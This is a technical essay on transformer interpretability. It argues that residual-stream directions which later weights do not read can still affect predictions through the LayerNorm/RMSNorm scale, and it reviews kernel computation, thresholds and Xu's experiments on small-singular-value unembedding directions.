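# When an Unread Residual-Stream Direction Still Matters: Normalization Scale and the Limits of Weight-Kernel Arguments

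## The residual stream, normalization layers, and the argument that unread directions do not matter

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens and represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers ($d$ is 768 in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B). These vectors pass through a stack of blocks. A matrix called the unembedding then converts the final vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

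A block does not overwrite the vector it receives. It has two sublayers: attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Each adds its output to the vector. At any depth the vector is therefore a running sum of the token's embedding and every sublayer output so far, and researchers call this sum the residual stream. Most language models use the pre-norm arrangement, in which a sublayer works on a normalized copy of the stream and adds its result to the unnormalized original:

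$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x_{\text{mid}})).$$

Attention also uses the normalized vectors of earlier tokens, which this shorthand omits. The model normalizes the stream once more before the unembedding.

People who study or modify these models often want to know which directions in the stream matter. A direction is a vector $k$ in the same $d$-dimensional space, and the stream at a given token can contain a lot of it, a little or none. Because of the normalization layers, removing $k$ from the stream can change the model's behavior even if the weights of every later layer show no response to $k$.

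### What a normalization layer computes

The two standard versions are LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and the Pythia models use, and RMSNorm, which the Llama and Qwen models use. LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)\mathbf{1}}{s(x)} + b, \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\,\lVert x - \mu(x)\mathbf{1}\rVert^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the mean of the vector's coordinates, $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $b$ are learned vectors, the same for every input. The denominator $s(x)$ is the normalization scale: the standard deviation of the coordinates, with a small constant $\epsilon$ under the root to prevent division by zero. RMSNorm leaves out the mean subtraction and the bias:

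$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{s(x)}, \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\,\lVert x\rVert^2 + \epsilon}.$$

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes LayerNorm as a series of geometric steps. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, which removes the vector's component along $\mathbf{1}$. It then divides by the scale, which gives the remainder length $\sqrt{d}$ (up to $\epsilon$) whatever its original length, and finally applies the gain and bias. RMSNorm does the same without subtracting the mean. The residual stream tends to lengthen with depth because every sublayer adds to it, and normalization keeps the inputs of later sublayers at a steady size.

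Because normalization gives its output a fixed length of $\sqrt{d}$, making one part of the stream larger makes every other part smaller after normalization.

### Folding, read-in matrices and kernels

The normalized copy goes straight into a weight matrix. In attention these are the query, key and value matrices; in the MLP, the input matrix and, where there is one, the gate; in mixture-of-experts models, the router that assigns tokens to experts; at the end, the unembedding. Call any of these a read-in matrix, $W$. Nothing nonlinear happens between the gain and $W$, so the gain, the bias and the mean subtraction can all move into it. Write the mean subtraction as a matrix, $P = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ (with $P = I$ and $b = 0$ for RMSNorm). Then

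$$W\,\mathrm{Norm}(x) = \frac{W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P\,x}{s(x)} + Wb = \frac{A x}{s(x)} + Wb, \qquad A = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P.$$

The matrix $A$ is the folded matrix, and $Wb$ is a constant that does not depend on the stream. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) applies this step to each row of the unembedding. Token $t$, with unembedding row $w_t$, has an effective readout vector $u_t = P(\gamma \odot w_t)$, and its logit is $u_t^\top x / s(x)$ plus a constant.

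The division by $s(x)$ cannot be folded into a fixed matrix, because $s(x)$ has to be computed afresh for each vector. Doubling $x$ doubles $Mx$ for any fixed matrix $M$ but leaves $x/s(x)$ unchanged (again up to $\epsilon$), so no $M can replace the division. By contrast, engineers do fold batch normalization, common in image networks, into the neighbouring layer at inference, because it then divides by statistics already fixed in training. Murphy and Brostow prove a stronger result for RMSNorm. If an invertible linear map is applied to the stream before normalization, a fixed linear map applied afterwards can account for the difference only if the first map was a rotation (reflections allowed) with uniform scaling. Stretching the stream along one direction does not meet this condition, even if no later weight responds to that direction.

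The kernel of a matrix is the set of vectors it sends to zero. For a given point in the network, the common kernel is the set of directions that every folded matrix downstream of that point sends to zero. Three dimensions are enough to show the difference. Take two folded matrices with one row each:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

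The kernel of $A_1$ is the plane of vectors whose first two coordinates are equal, and the kernel of $A_2$ is the plane of vectors whose first two coordinates sum to zero. The planes intersect in the third axis, which is the common kernel. $A_1$ maps $(1, 1, 0)$ to zero but $A_2$ does not, so we would not ignore that vector. Both matrices map $k = (0, 0, 1)$ to zero.

### The kernel argument and the premise that fails

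The case for ignoring $k$ runs as follows.

1. Later layers take in the residual stream only through their read-in matrices.
2. Every one of those matrices, once folded, sends $k$ to zero.
3. So adding $k$ to the stream, or removing it, changes nothing that any later layer computes, and the output stays the same.

Premise 2 is a claim about weights, and anyone with the weights can check it. The trouble is in premise 1. Later layers also take in the stream through $s(x)$, and $s(x)$ depends on all of $x$ (all of its centred part, for LayerNorm). Leaving the constant $Wb$ aside:

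$$A(x + k) = Ax + Ak = Ax,$$

$$\text{readout before: } \frac{Ax}{s(x)} \qquad\qquad \text{readout after: } \frac{A(x+k)}{s(x+k)} = \frac{Ax}{s(x+k)}.$$

The numerators are equal, but the denominators generally differ. In the three-dimensional example, let $x = (2, 1, 2)$, with RMSNorm, a gain of one and $\epsilon$ ignored. The two matrices return 1 and 3, the scale is $\sqrt{9/3} \approx 1.73$, and the readouts are 0.58 and 1.73. Setting the third coordinate to zero leaves the matrix outputs at 1 and 3 but lowers the scale to $\sqrt{5/3} \approx 1.29$, which raises the readouts to 0.77 and 2.32. Both readouts grow by about a third, though neither matrix has a weight on the third coordinate. In a real model, the size of this factor depends on how much of the stream's length lies along $k$.

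*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) writes the same point as an identity. It splits the effect of any change to the stream into a direct term, which keeps the old denominator, and an indirect term, which comes from the new one. For a change orthogonal to the readout direction, the direct term contributes nothing to the readout, but the indirect term still contributes whenever the scale has changed and the altered stream has a nonzero readout to rescale. The paper also notes that a large perturbation orthogonal to the readout has no effect, which is consistent with the identity because it refers to the vector after normalization. The kernel argument is sound for changes to that normalized vector, and I think much of the confusion comes from applying it to the raw stream, where people usually intervene.

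Published papers state the premise in forms that look harmless. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) states that a linear readout depends on the stream only through its projection onto vocabulary directions. This is true of the readout matrix but omits the normalization that divides the stream before the matrix is applied. *FreeRet* (2025), a method for turning language models into search engines without further training, gives what it presents as a simplified argument that training leaves part of the final hidden state uncontrolled. It shows that the gradient of the training loss has no component along the part of the hidden state outside the span of the unembedding vectors, but its formula has no normalization. An RMSNorm between the hidden state and the unembedding, with its gain folded into the unembedding, removes the gradient's component along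 the hidden state, making the gradient perpendicular to that state (up to $\epsilon$). The removed component is a multiple of the hidden state, which lies partly outside the span, so the remaining gradient generally does have a component along the supposedly uncontrolled part.

A normalized readout does ignore changes that only rescale the whole stream. *READ* (2026), a method for tracing a video classifier's output back to its input, points out that such a contribution deserves no credit, because the logit depends on the stream's direction and not on its length. A contribution of this kind is parallel to $x$, whereas adding $k$ tilts the stream towards $k$ unless the two are already parallel. Because $x$ differs from input to input, the weights alone cannot determine which changes are inert. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) defines a direction as causally inert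 at a given input if the derivative of the output logits along it is zero. That derivative accounts for every later normalization denominator as well as every later weight matrix. It describes only very small changes, though, so deleting a large component can still have an effect that the derivative misses.

Under LayerNorm, the kernel argument does hold for one direction, the all-ones vector. This vector lies in the kernel of every folded matrix because $P\mathbf{1} = 0$, and the mean subtraction removes it before the layer computes $s(x)$, so adding it changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. The residual stream usually has only a small component in this direction. Gupta and colleagues passed a million Wikipedia tokens through seven models and found the stream perpendicular to the all-ones vector on average in all but GPT-2 XL. Under RMSNorm, the all-ones vector counts towards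 the scale like any other.

### Frozen and recomputed scale

Researchers know that the denominator $s$ can change when the residual stream is modified, and many deliberately keep it fixed. A modification's effect at frozen scale is its effect when $s$ keeps its value from the unmodified input. Its effect at recomputed scale is its effect when the model computes $s$ again from the modified stream, as it does in ordinary use.

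Freezing makes contributions additive. The stream is a sum, $x = \sum_i c_i$, with one term per component, and at frozen scale the readout splits the same way:

$$\frac{Ax}{s(x)} = \sum_i \frac{A c_i}{s(x)}.$$

When the normalization scale is fixed, each component gets a number, and the numbers add up to the readout (biases aside). If the scale changed with each component, each component's contribution would depend on all the others, and there would be no unique way to divide the total. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) give this reason explicitly in *The Hydra Effect*. To measure how much each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model contributes to the logit of the most likely token, they fix the RMSNorm factor at its value from the forward pass, which makes each layer's effect on the logits linear. Murphy and Brostow hold the final scale fixed when they derive the direction at an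 earlier layer that most strongly promotes a given word. Fixing the scale is reasonable for both purposes, and the resulting error is sometimes tiny.

Attribution at frozen scale cannot test whether $k$ matters, because the kernel argument is correct when every denominator is frozen. The next sublayer receives the same input with or without $k$, so it writes the same output, and the stream still differs only by $k$. The same holds at every later sublayer, so the logits are unchanged. An attribution of zero for $k$ at frozen scale therefore follows from $Ak = 0$ and adds no evidence that the model would run unchanged without $k$.

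One can also freeze the normalization scale in a running model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) records the denominator of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small on an intact run, then replays those values while removing attention heads. It calls this a scale freeze, or a full freeze if the recorded means are also held fixed. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) first measures at fixed scale, then repeats the comparison with the scale recomputed.

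### Decisions that rest on the argument

The most common mistake is to dismiss a component because it writes along the unread direction $k$. An analyst who ranks neurons or attention heads by their frozen-scale contribution to the logits will give such a component a score of zero. Some neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 are known to be underrated in this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that these entropy neurons have large output weights pointing almost exclusively into directions that the unembedding nearly sends to zero. They increase the norm of the residual stream but have little direct effect on the logits. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) then examined the same neurons in versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average made almost no difference to the output of these versions, so in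 the ordinary model the neuron must act mainly through LayerNorm's denominator.

Whether unread directions matter affects how researchers use ablation, which means removing a component and watching what changes. Researchers who trust the kernel argument may skip the experiment because they already expect a null result from the weights. Others may run it, see later components contribute more to the output, and conclude that these are acting as backups, when part of the increase could come from a smaller normalization denominator. *Conditional Co-Ablation* checked for this by freezing the normalization scale and found that, in that case, the backups were real.

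Editors rely on the argument to claim that a change to the stream has no side effects if it lies in the common kernel. Xu observes that editing and concept-erasure methods such as AlphaEdit and LEACE use a small or null change to the representation as their safeguard, though Xu did not test these methods. A vector added along $k$ would pass a check of the weights but still shrink or enlarge the input to every later read-in matrix.

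Whether compression preserves the output depends on whether it shrinks the read-in matrix or the residual stream. If an engineer deletes the part of a read-in matrix that acts on $k$ and the model still computes $s(x)$ from the full stream, the output doesn't change, because that part only ever produced zeros. Deleting $k$ from the stream itself, so that the model stores and adds fewer numbers per token, also removes its length from the denominator, which can change the output. Inspecting the weights therefore justifies only the cut to the matrix, although it may seem to justify both.

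## Finding the directions that later weights do not read

Checking whether later layers read a direction $k$ requires only the weights, not a forward pass. The check uses the eigenvectors of one $d \times d$ matrix. But trained models have almost no directions that every later matrix sends exactly to zero, so most published claims about unread directions concern directions that the matrices amplify less than others.

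### Computing the common kernel

Finding the unread directions starts with a list of every read-in matrix after a chosen point in the network, such as the stream after block 10. The list includes the query, key and value matrices of all heads in each later block, the input matrix of each later MLP, and the unembedding. A gated MLP has two input matrices, the gate and the up-projection, and a mixture-of-experts block has a router plus the input matrices of every expert.

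*The Geometry of Learning* (2026) distinguishes the query and key matrices, which it calls direct reads, from the value and MLP input matrices, whose results return to the stream only through an output matrix. If that output matrix maps the result to zero, reading the direction has no effect. A test that checks only the read-in matrices therefore rejects a few directions that would be harmless at frozen scale, but it never accepts a direction that a later matrix reads.

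Next, fold each matrix with the gain of the normalization layer directly in front of it. Attention and the MLP have separate normalization layers even within one block, so a coordinate that one gain suppresses may pass through the next at full strength. Then sum the Gram matrices $A_i^\top A_i$ of the folded matrices:

$$G = \sum_i A_i^\top A_i, \qquad k^\top G\,k = \sum_i \lVert A_i k\rVert^2.$$

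A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so the kernel of $G$ is the common kernel. For the two one-row matrices in the earlier three-dimensional example, $G$ is diagonal with entries 2, 2 and 0, so its kernel is the third axis. $G$ has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the total squared response of all the matrices to a unit step along its eigenvector.

The eigenvalues of $G$ are the squares of singular values, so the small ones are easily lost to rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, a singular value below a few ten-thousandths of the largest is unreliable. Xu accumulates the Gram matrix of the unembedding in 64-bit arithmetic, one block of vocabulary rows at a time.

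The matrices also differ greatly in size. An unembedding with 100,000 rows can dominate the sum, and then a direction that one key matrix reads strongly looks almost unread. A relative response for each matrix avoids this:

$$\rho_i(k) = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\lVert A_i k\rVert}{\lVert A_i\rVert_F} \qquad (\lVert k\rVert = 1),$$

where $\lVert A_i\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The value is 0 if $k$ lies in the kernel of $A_i$ and 1 if $A_i$ amplifies $k$ as much as a typical direction. Dividing each Gram matrix by its trace before summing gives every matrix the same weight and leaves the exact kernel unchanged. For any candidate that comes out, the number to report is the largest $\rho_i$ over all the matrices, because one matrix that reads $k$ is enough to break the kernel argument.

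### Why the exact kernel is usually trivial

Cancedda (2024) reports in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* that Llama-2 7B has a 4,096-dimensional stream, 32 blocks, an MLP width of 11,008 and a vocabulary of 32,000. In each block, the query, key and value matrices have 4,096 rows each and the two MLP input matrices have 11,008 each, for a total of 34,304. The 32 blocks and the unembedding together have about 1.13 million rows. A direction in the common kernel must be perpendicular to every row, so 4,096 linearly independent rows rule out everything except the zero vector. Even after the last block, where only the unembedding remains, there are 32,000 rows for 4,096 dimensions.

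Training does not force those rows to lie exactly in a smaller subspace. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, a method for detecting false statements by language models, start with an unembedding that has some singular values of exactly zero, but acknowledge that such zeros are rare in practice. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, also call the strict null space brittle for learned matrices and use a threshold instead.

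A single matrix can have a very large kernel, so it is easy to overrate the finding that one matrix does not read a direction. In Llama-2 70B, groups of query heads share keys, so a block's key matrix has only 1,024 rows for 8,192 dimensions. Its kernel therefore has at least 7,168 dimensions, seven eighths of the stream. The same block's query matrix has 8,192 rows and each MLP input matrix has 28,672, so these matrices may read the whole stream. As the chosen point moves earlier, the common kernel can only shrink or stay the same, because more matrices come after that point.

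### Where near-kernels arise

Under LayerNorm, the all-ones vector is counted as unread and is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue zero (up to rounding). Adding a multiple of it to the residual stream doesn't change the denominator either, so an analyst can ignore it. Xu removes it first by writing the normalized state in $d-1$ coordinates, which leaves 2,047 directions in Pythia-1B.

A small normalization gain can also leave a direction nearly unread. Under RMSNorm, a folded matrix responds to a unit step along coordinate $j$ with $\gamma_j$ times column $j$ of $W$. If $\gamma_j$ is close to zero, every matrix behind that normalization layer barely responds to the coordinate, whatever its weights are. At the end of the network, where only the final normalization remains, one small gain is enough. Earlier on, the gain at $j$ would have to be small in every later normalization layer. Under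 LayerNorm, a step along coordinate $j$ also shifts the mean, and subtracting the mean spreads a little of the step over all the other coordinates. A difference between two zero-gain coordinates does lie exactly in the kernel, because it leaves the mean unchanged. Coordinates with a tiny gain can hold unusually large values, as in the Qwen models below.

The most studied near-kernel consists of the stream directions with the smallest singular values in the unembedding. The singular value decomposition $A = \sum_i \sigma_i a_i v_i^\top$ lists perpendicular directions $v_i$ of the stream, from the one that $A$ amplifies most to the one it amplifies least. A unit step along $v_i$ changes the logits by $\sigma_i a_i$. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* found that in GPT-2 small the singular values drop sharply towards zero around index 755 of 768, which leaves about a dozen directions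 that the unembedding maps almost to zero. The paper also compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in dropout, a training method that randomly zeroes parts of the stream. Dropout produced a larger near-kernel, perhaps because it encourages redundant encoding, which creates linear dependencies in the unembedding.

The ten other models Xu examined have no such drop. In each, the largest singular value in the lowest 5% is within 0.3% of the next one above it. The mean squared singular value in this group is 0.31 to 0.41 times the average over all directions, so in terms of $\rho$ the unembedding still responds to these directions at about 56 to 64% of typical strength. Only the two Qwen models have any singular values close to zero in this group, two in one model and three in the other, and these come from near-zero gains.

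Before the last block, attention may read a direction well even if the unembedding barely amplifies it, so checking the unembedding alone does not show that later weights leave the direction unread. Cancedda projected the read-in matrices of the Llama-2 models onto the unembedding's singular directions and found that they read very different parts of the spectrum. In Llama-2 13B, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very long vector into the first token's stream, almost entirely within the lowest 5% of the unembedding's spectrum. Later attention heads use this vector to direct attention to the first token when they have nothing useful to attend to, a pattern called an attention sink. Filtering out the lowest 5% after layer 3 raised the loss considerably. When Cancedda kept those directions and instead removed a different quarter of the spectrum after layer 12, the average loss rose only from 2.47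 to 2.74.

### Raw, folded and vocabulary-centred unembeddings

Papers that analyse the bottom of the spectrum do not all decompose the same matrix. The raw unembedding $W$ acts on the stream after the gain is applied, whereas people usually intervene before it. Suppose $W$ has the single row $(1, -1)$ and the gain is $(2, 1)$. The kernel of $W$ is the line through $(1, 1)$. Folding the gain into $W$ gives $(2, -1)$, whose kernel is the line through $(1, 2)$ and which maps $(1, 1)$ to 1. Deleting the raw kernel from the stream therefore removes a direction that the model reads.

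Vocabulary centring subtracts the average row of the unembedding matrix from every row, so that the centred logits at each position sum to zero over the vocabulary. It differs from the mean subtraction in LayerNorm, which runs over the stream's coordinates rather than over tokens. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so a direction that raises all logits equally has no direct effect on the prediction, even though it can have a large singular value in the uncentred matrix. Centring enlarges the exact kernel by at most one dimension, but it can reorder the rest of the spectrum. For questions about next-token probabilities, the right matrix is the unembedding with the gain folded in, the vocabulary mean removed and, in LayerNorm models, the stream mean also removed.

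The choice affects how much of the state the near-kernel seems to hold. Xu measured the lowest 5% of directions in the raw spectrum, the version that Hu and colleagues use, and found that they contain 24% of the squared length of the state entering the unembedding in Llama-3.1-8B, 47% in Qwen3-1.7B and 69% in Qwen3-8B.

### Choosing a threshold

Without an exact kernel, researchers must choose a threshold below which a response counts as zero. Existing rules differ in which matrix they use and how they set that threshold.

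| Work | Matrix | Rule for the effective kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Cancedda | Unembedding, folded, not vocabulary-centred | Lowest 5% of singular values |
| *Confidence Regulation Neurons* | Unembedding, folded and centred | Lowest 12 of 768 directions (GPT-2 small), lowest 40 of 4,096 (Llama-2 7B) |
| Hu and colleagues | Raw unembedding | Lowest 5%, or 256 directions in the best detection setting |
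| Xu | Unembedding, folded and centred | Lowest 5% |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Each read-in matrix, no gain in the definition | Eigenvalue of the Gram matrix at most 1% of the largest, and a tail holding at most 1% of the total |

The cut at 12 follows a visible drop in GPT-2 small's spectrum. A fixed 5% cut returns a subspace even when the matrix has no near-kernel. Hu and colleagues justify their cut on the grounds that the discarded singular values make up a small share of the total. By Xu's figures for the folded and centred unembedding, the lowest 5% of directions hold about 1.6 to 2.1% of the sum of squared singular values, so a matrix can easily meet this condition while still amplifying every direction substantially.

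The rule of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues is stricter because a direction has to pass both parts, but an eigenvalue at 1% of the largest is still a singular value at 10% of the largest. They apply the rule to massive activations, extremely large values in a few fixed coordinates, in three Llama-type models and a Qwen3 model that they trained themselves. They also give each coordinate a score that equals $1/(1+\rho^2)$ when $\rho$ is the relative response of an unfolded matrix. The median massive coordinate scores 0.70 to 0.78 for the value matrices, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of roughly 0.53 to 0.65, and about 0.72 to 0.83 for the MLP input matrices.

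Almost every massive coordinate scores higher than almost every ordinary one, so the groups do differ, but only in degree. These matrices still read the massive coordinates at more than half the usual strength. The paper also takes each coordinate's score from the layer that reads it most weakly, whereas a test for the common kernel would need the layer that reads it most strongly.

A direction that lies mostly inside an effective kernel does not necessarily produce a weak response either. In the 1.28-billion-parameter Llama model, the median massive coordinate has 63% of its squared length in the effective kernel of the key matrix, but its direct score is 0.55, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.9. The remaining 37% lies along directions that the key matrix amplifies well.

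### Small singular values and large effects on the prediction

All of these thresholds are based on the assumption that a small response means a small effect. Xu tested that assumption at the final hidden state, which is the residual stream after the last block. Only the final normalization, the unembedding and the softmax follow it, so no later layer can compensate for a change.

The ten models were seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B, and the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Each processed 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens. Xu sorted the directions of the folded and centred unembedding by singular value and divided them into twenty bands of equal size, with 26 to 205 directions in the bottom band, depending on the model. For each of 1,024 test documents, Xu replaced the state's component in the bottom band with its average over the other 512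 documents, which removes whatever distinguished the test document in that band. For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces of the same dimension and rescaled each change to the length of the bottom-band change. In the main experiment, Xu held the normalization scale at its original value.

Xu measured each change in three ways. The logit distance $D$ is the squared length of the change in the centred logits. The prediction change $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old next-token distribution to the new one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The loss change is the increase in the negative log probability of the actual next token.

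In every model, the bottom-band change moved the logits less than random changes of equal length did, as the small singular values imply. But it changed the prediction several times as much (3.5 times in Qwen3-8B, 4.1 times in Qwen3-1.7B). The average loss rose by 0.17 to 1.23 nats, also several times the rise under the random changes. The most probable token changed in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% under the random changes.

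Xu's explanation turns on which tokens the two measures count. Writing $\delta_t$ for the change in token $t$'s logit, $p_t$ for its probability and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary,

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2, \qquad K \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'}p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2,$$

where the approximation for $K$ holds for small changes. The logit distance counts every pair of tokens equally, and nearly all pairs consist of tokens that could not plausibly come next. The prediction change gives nearly all its weight to pairs of plausible tokens.

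Xu's example is "She poured the milk into the". If the model splits its probability evenly between "cup" and "glass", raising one logit by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 gives $D = 0.5$ and moves the probabilities to about 73% and 27%. Shifting the logits of 50,000 implausible tokens by 0.1 each, half of them up and half down, gives $D = 500$ but barely changes the probabilities.

A singular value sums over the vocabulary in the same way. It is small when tokens in general hardly differ along a direction, but two particular tokens, such as "cup" and "glass", may still differ along it. Xu took the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two most probable tokens in each document and measured the share of its squared length that lay in the bottom band. A random direction would have 5% there. The leading pair had several times as much, while two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary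 had less than 5%. Part of the reason is that probable tokens tend to be common ones. Pairs drawn according to the tokens' average probability had 7.2 to 10.8 times the share of a uniformly drawn pair, and the leading pair had 1.29 to 1.59 times the share of those pairs.

If this account is right, flattening the prediction should remove the effect, and it does. When Xu raised the softmax temperature to 8, which spreads probability over many more tokens, the bottom band's prediction change fell to between 0.09 and 0.30 times that of the random changes. This almost exactly matches the ratio of their logit distances.

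The most affected tenth of documents accounted for most of the extra loss compared with the random changes, while the median document showed almost none (between −0.13 and 0.02 nats). In the most affected documents, the leading candidates tended to differ strongly along the bottom band. The lowest directions are not the most important overall, since removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom band in nine of the ten models. But a singular value is a poor guide to importance at the bottom of the spectrum, where analysts most often rely on it.

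The result is fairly robust. Xu repeated the comparison at other token positions, on computer code and in two instruction-tuned models, and the equal-length result held in 55 of 56 combinations. It also held in all ten models with the folded but uncentred unembedding, and in all but the smallest, Pythia-70M, with the raw unembedding.

There is still a case in which a small singular value does make a direct effect negligible. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives the inequality that the KL divergence is at most half the squared logit distance. If a change has component $\alpha_i$ along each $v_i$ in the normalized state, its squared logit distance is $\sum_i \alpha_i^2\sigma_i^2$, so at frozen scale

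$$K \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i^2\,\sigma_i^2.$$

A total of 0.02 guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 nats, regardless of which tokens are plausible. Computing the bound requires the absolute sizes of both the component and the singular value, so it is not enough to rank a direction last in the spectrum or to show that it moves the logits less than a random direction does. The bound applies only to changes in the final hidden state, because earlier changes pass through nonlinear layers first.

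In Xu's compression experiment, dropping the lowest 20% of singular directions from the unembedding, with a corrected bias, raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than dropping random directions. Xu then ranked the same directions by their estimated effect on the prediction, averaged over the calibration documents. Dropping the lowest 20% by this ranking raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than dropping random directions. Anyone looking for directions to ignore at the output can compute this ranking once, from a few hundred documents.

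### Two routes to the output

Xu's main result holds the scale frozen, so it must come entirely from the unembedding's small response to the bottom band. When Xu let the model recompute the scale from the changed state, changing the bottom band still altered the prediction and raised the loss more than random changes of equal length in every model.

Recomputing the scale multiplies the state's contribution to the logits by a common factor, which makes the prediction more or less confident. To check whether that factor explained the result, Xu removed the part of each logit change that was parallel to the original logits. In all ten models, the remainder still changed the prediction more than the corresponding remainder for random changes did, so a uniform rescaling of the logits cannot fully account for the effect.

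In the 56 further combinations, the bottom band's prediction change relative to random was 1.00 to 1.21 times its value at frozen scale. This range bounds how much more the bottom band gains from the recomputed scale than random changes of the same length do. It does not measure the scale's overall effect, which could still be large, because the random changes altered the scale too and any effect common to both cancels in the ratio.

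In the Qwen models, most directions in the bottom band act through their direct readout, but a few can matter only through the denominator. Near-zero gains give two of the 205 directions in Qwen3-8B's bottom band, and three of the 102 in Qwen3-1.7B's, singular values below a twentieth of the band's median. These few directions carry on average 43% of the band change's squared length in Qwen3-8B and 38% in Qwen3-1.7B. They contribute almost nothing at frozen scale, but the random changes still have to match their length, so including them lowers the ratio of the band's prediction change to the random one. When Xu left them out, that ratio rose from 3.5 to 7.7 in Qwen3-8B and from 4.1 to 8.5 in Qwen3-1.7B.

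Both effects appear when the change in a readout is written out. For any change $\delta$ to the stream, leaving the constant $Wb$ aside,

$$\frac{A(x+\delta)}{s(x+\delta)} - \frac{Ax}{s(x)} = \underbrace{\frac{A\delta}{s(x+\delta)}}_{\text{direct readout}} + \underbrace{Ax\left(\frac{1}{s(x+\delta)}-\frac{1}{s(x)}\right)}_{\text{scale}}.$$

In an exact kernel, the direct term is zero and only the scale term remains. Both terms are present in an effective kernel, and their sizes are largely independent because the direct term depends on how $A$ responds to $\delta$, while the scale term depends on how much $\delta$ changes the length of the (centred) stream. For example, neurons that write into the unembedding's effective kernel can act mainly through the scale, even though Xu found a strong direct effect for the band as a whole.

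The two terms also leave different traces at the output. The direct term can move "cup" past "glass". The scale term multiplies all logits by one positive factor, so under RMSNorm it changes the model's confidence and never the order of the tokens. (Under LayerNorm the constant $Wb$ does not scale with the rest, so the order can shift slightly.)

This limits what Hu and colleagues' evidence can support. They say the information loss from the lowest 5% of singular values "can be safely ignored", and they support this by truncating the unembedding and showing that the tokens the model would have chosen keep their top ranks. Truncating the matrix does not change the state or its denominator, so the experiment does not test the scale term. Even if it did, a ranking of tokens could not have revealed the term's effect under RMSNorm.

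Even for the direct term, the result may not hold for other text. When Xu applied the same truncation to Llama-3.1-8B on web documents, the original top token stayed first in 47% of them, compared with 68% after removing random components of equal length. Hu and colleagues used question-answering prompts and scored the tokens differently, which may explain part of the difference between their result and Xu's. Their detector also identifies false answers well from the discarded component, so that component carries useful information.

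## Calculating the scale change and its effect on later readouts

If $k$ lies exactly in the common kernel, the direct term is zero, and every effect of adding or removing $k$ starts with a change in a normalization denominator. A single number measures this change at each normalization layer. At the final layer, that number nearly determines the effect on the prediction. At earlier layers, attention and the MLPs convert the change in scale into changes along directions that later matrices read.

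### The scale ratio

Add $ak$ to the stream, where $a$ is a number. The squared length of the centred stream becomes

$$\lVert P(x+ak)\rVert^2 = \lVert Px\rVert^2 + 2a\,(Px\cdot Pk) + a^2\lVert Pk\rVert^2,$$

with $P = I$ for RMSNorm. The scale ratio is the old denominator divided by the new one:

$$c = \frac{s(x)}{s(x+ak)} = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert Px\rVert^2 + d\epsilon}{\lVert Px\rVert^2 + 2a\,(Px\cdot Pk) + a^2\lVert Pk\rVert^2 + d\epsilon}}.$$

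The numerator $Ax$ stays the same, so $c$ multiplies the readout of every matrix applied to that normalization layer's output, excluding any biases. The constant $\epsilon$ moves $c$ closer to 1, but the effect is noticeable only when the stream's mean squared coordinate is almost as small as $\epsilon$. *ArchSpace* (2026), a project that records research on model architectures, lists $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ for its Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 configurations. The calculations below omit $\epsilon$.

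It helps to measure the added vector relative to the stream. With $r = a\lVert Pk\rVert / \lVert Px\rVert$ and $\theta$ for the angle between $Px$ and $Pk$,

$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2r\cos\theta + r^2}}.$$

When $k$ is perpendicular to the stream, the middle term vanishes and $c = 1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, or about $1 - r^2/2$ for small $r$. Adding a vector one-tenth as long as the stream shrinks the readouts by 0.5%, and adding one as long as the stream shrinks them by 29%. The derivative of $c$ with respect to $a$ is zero at $a = 0$, so a gradient method assigns $k$ no effect at this normalization layer, even though a long enough vector along $k$ would have a large effect.

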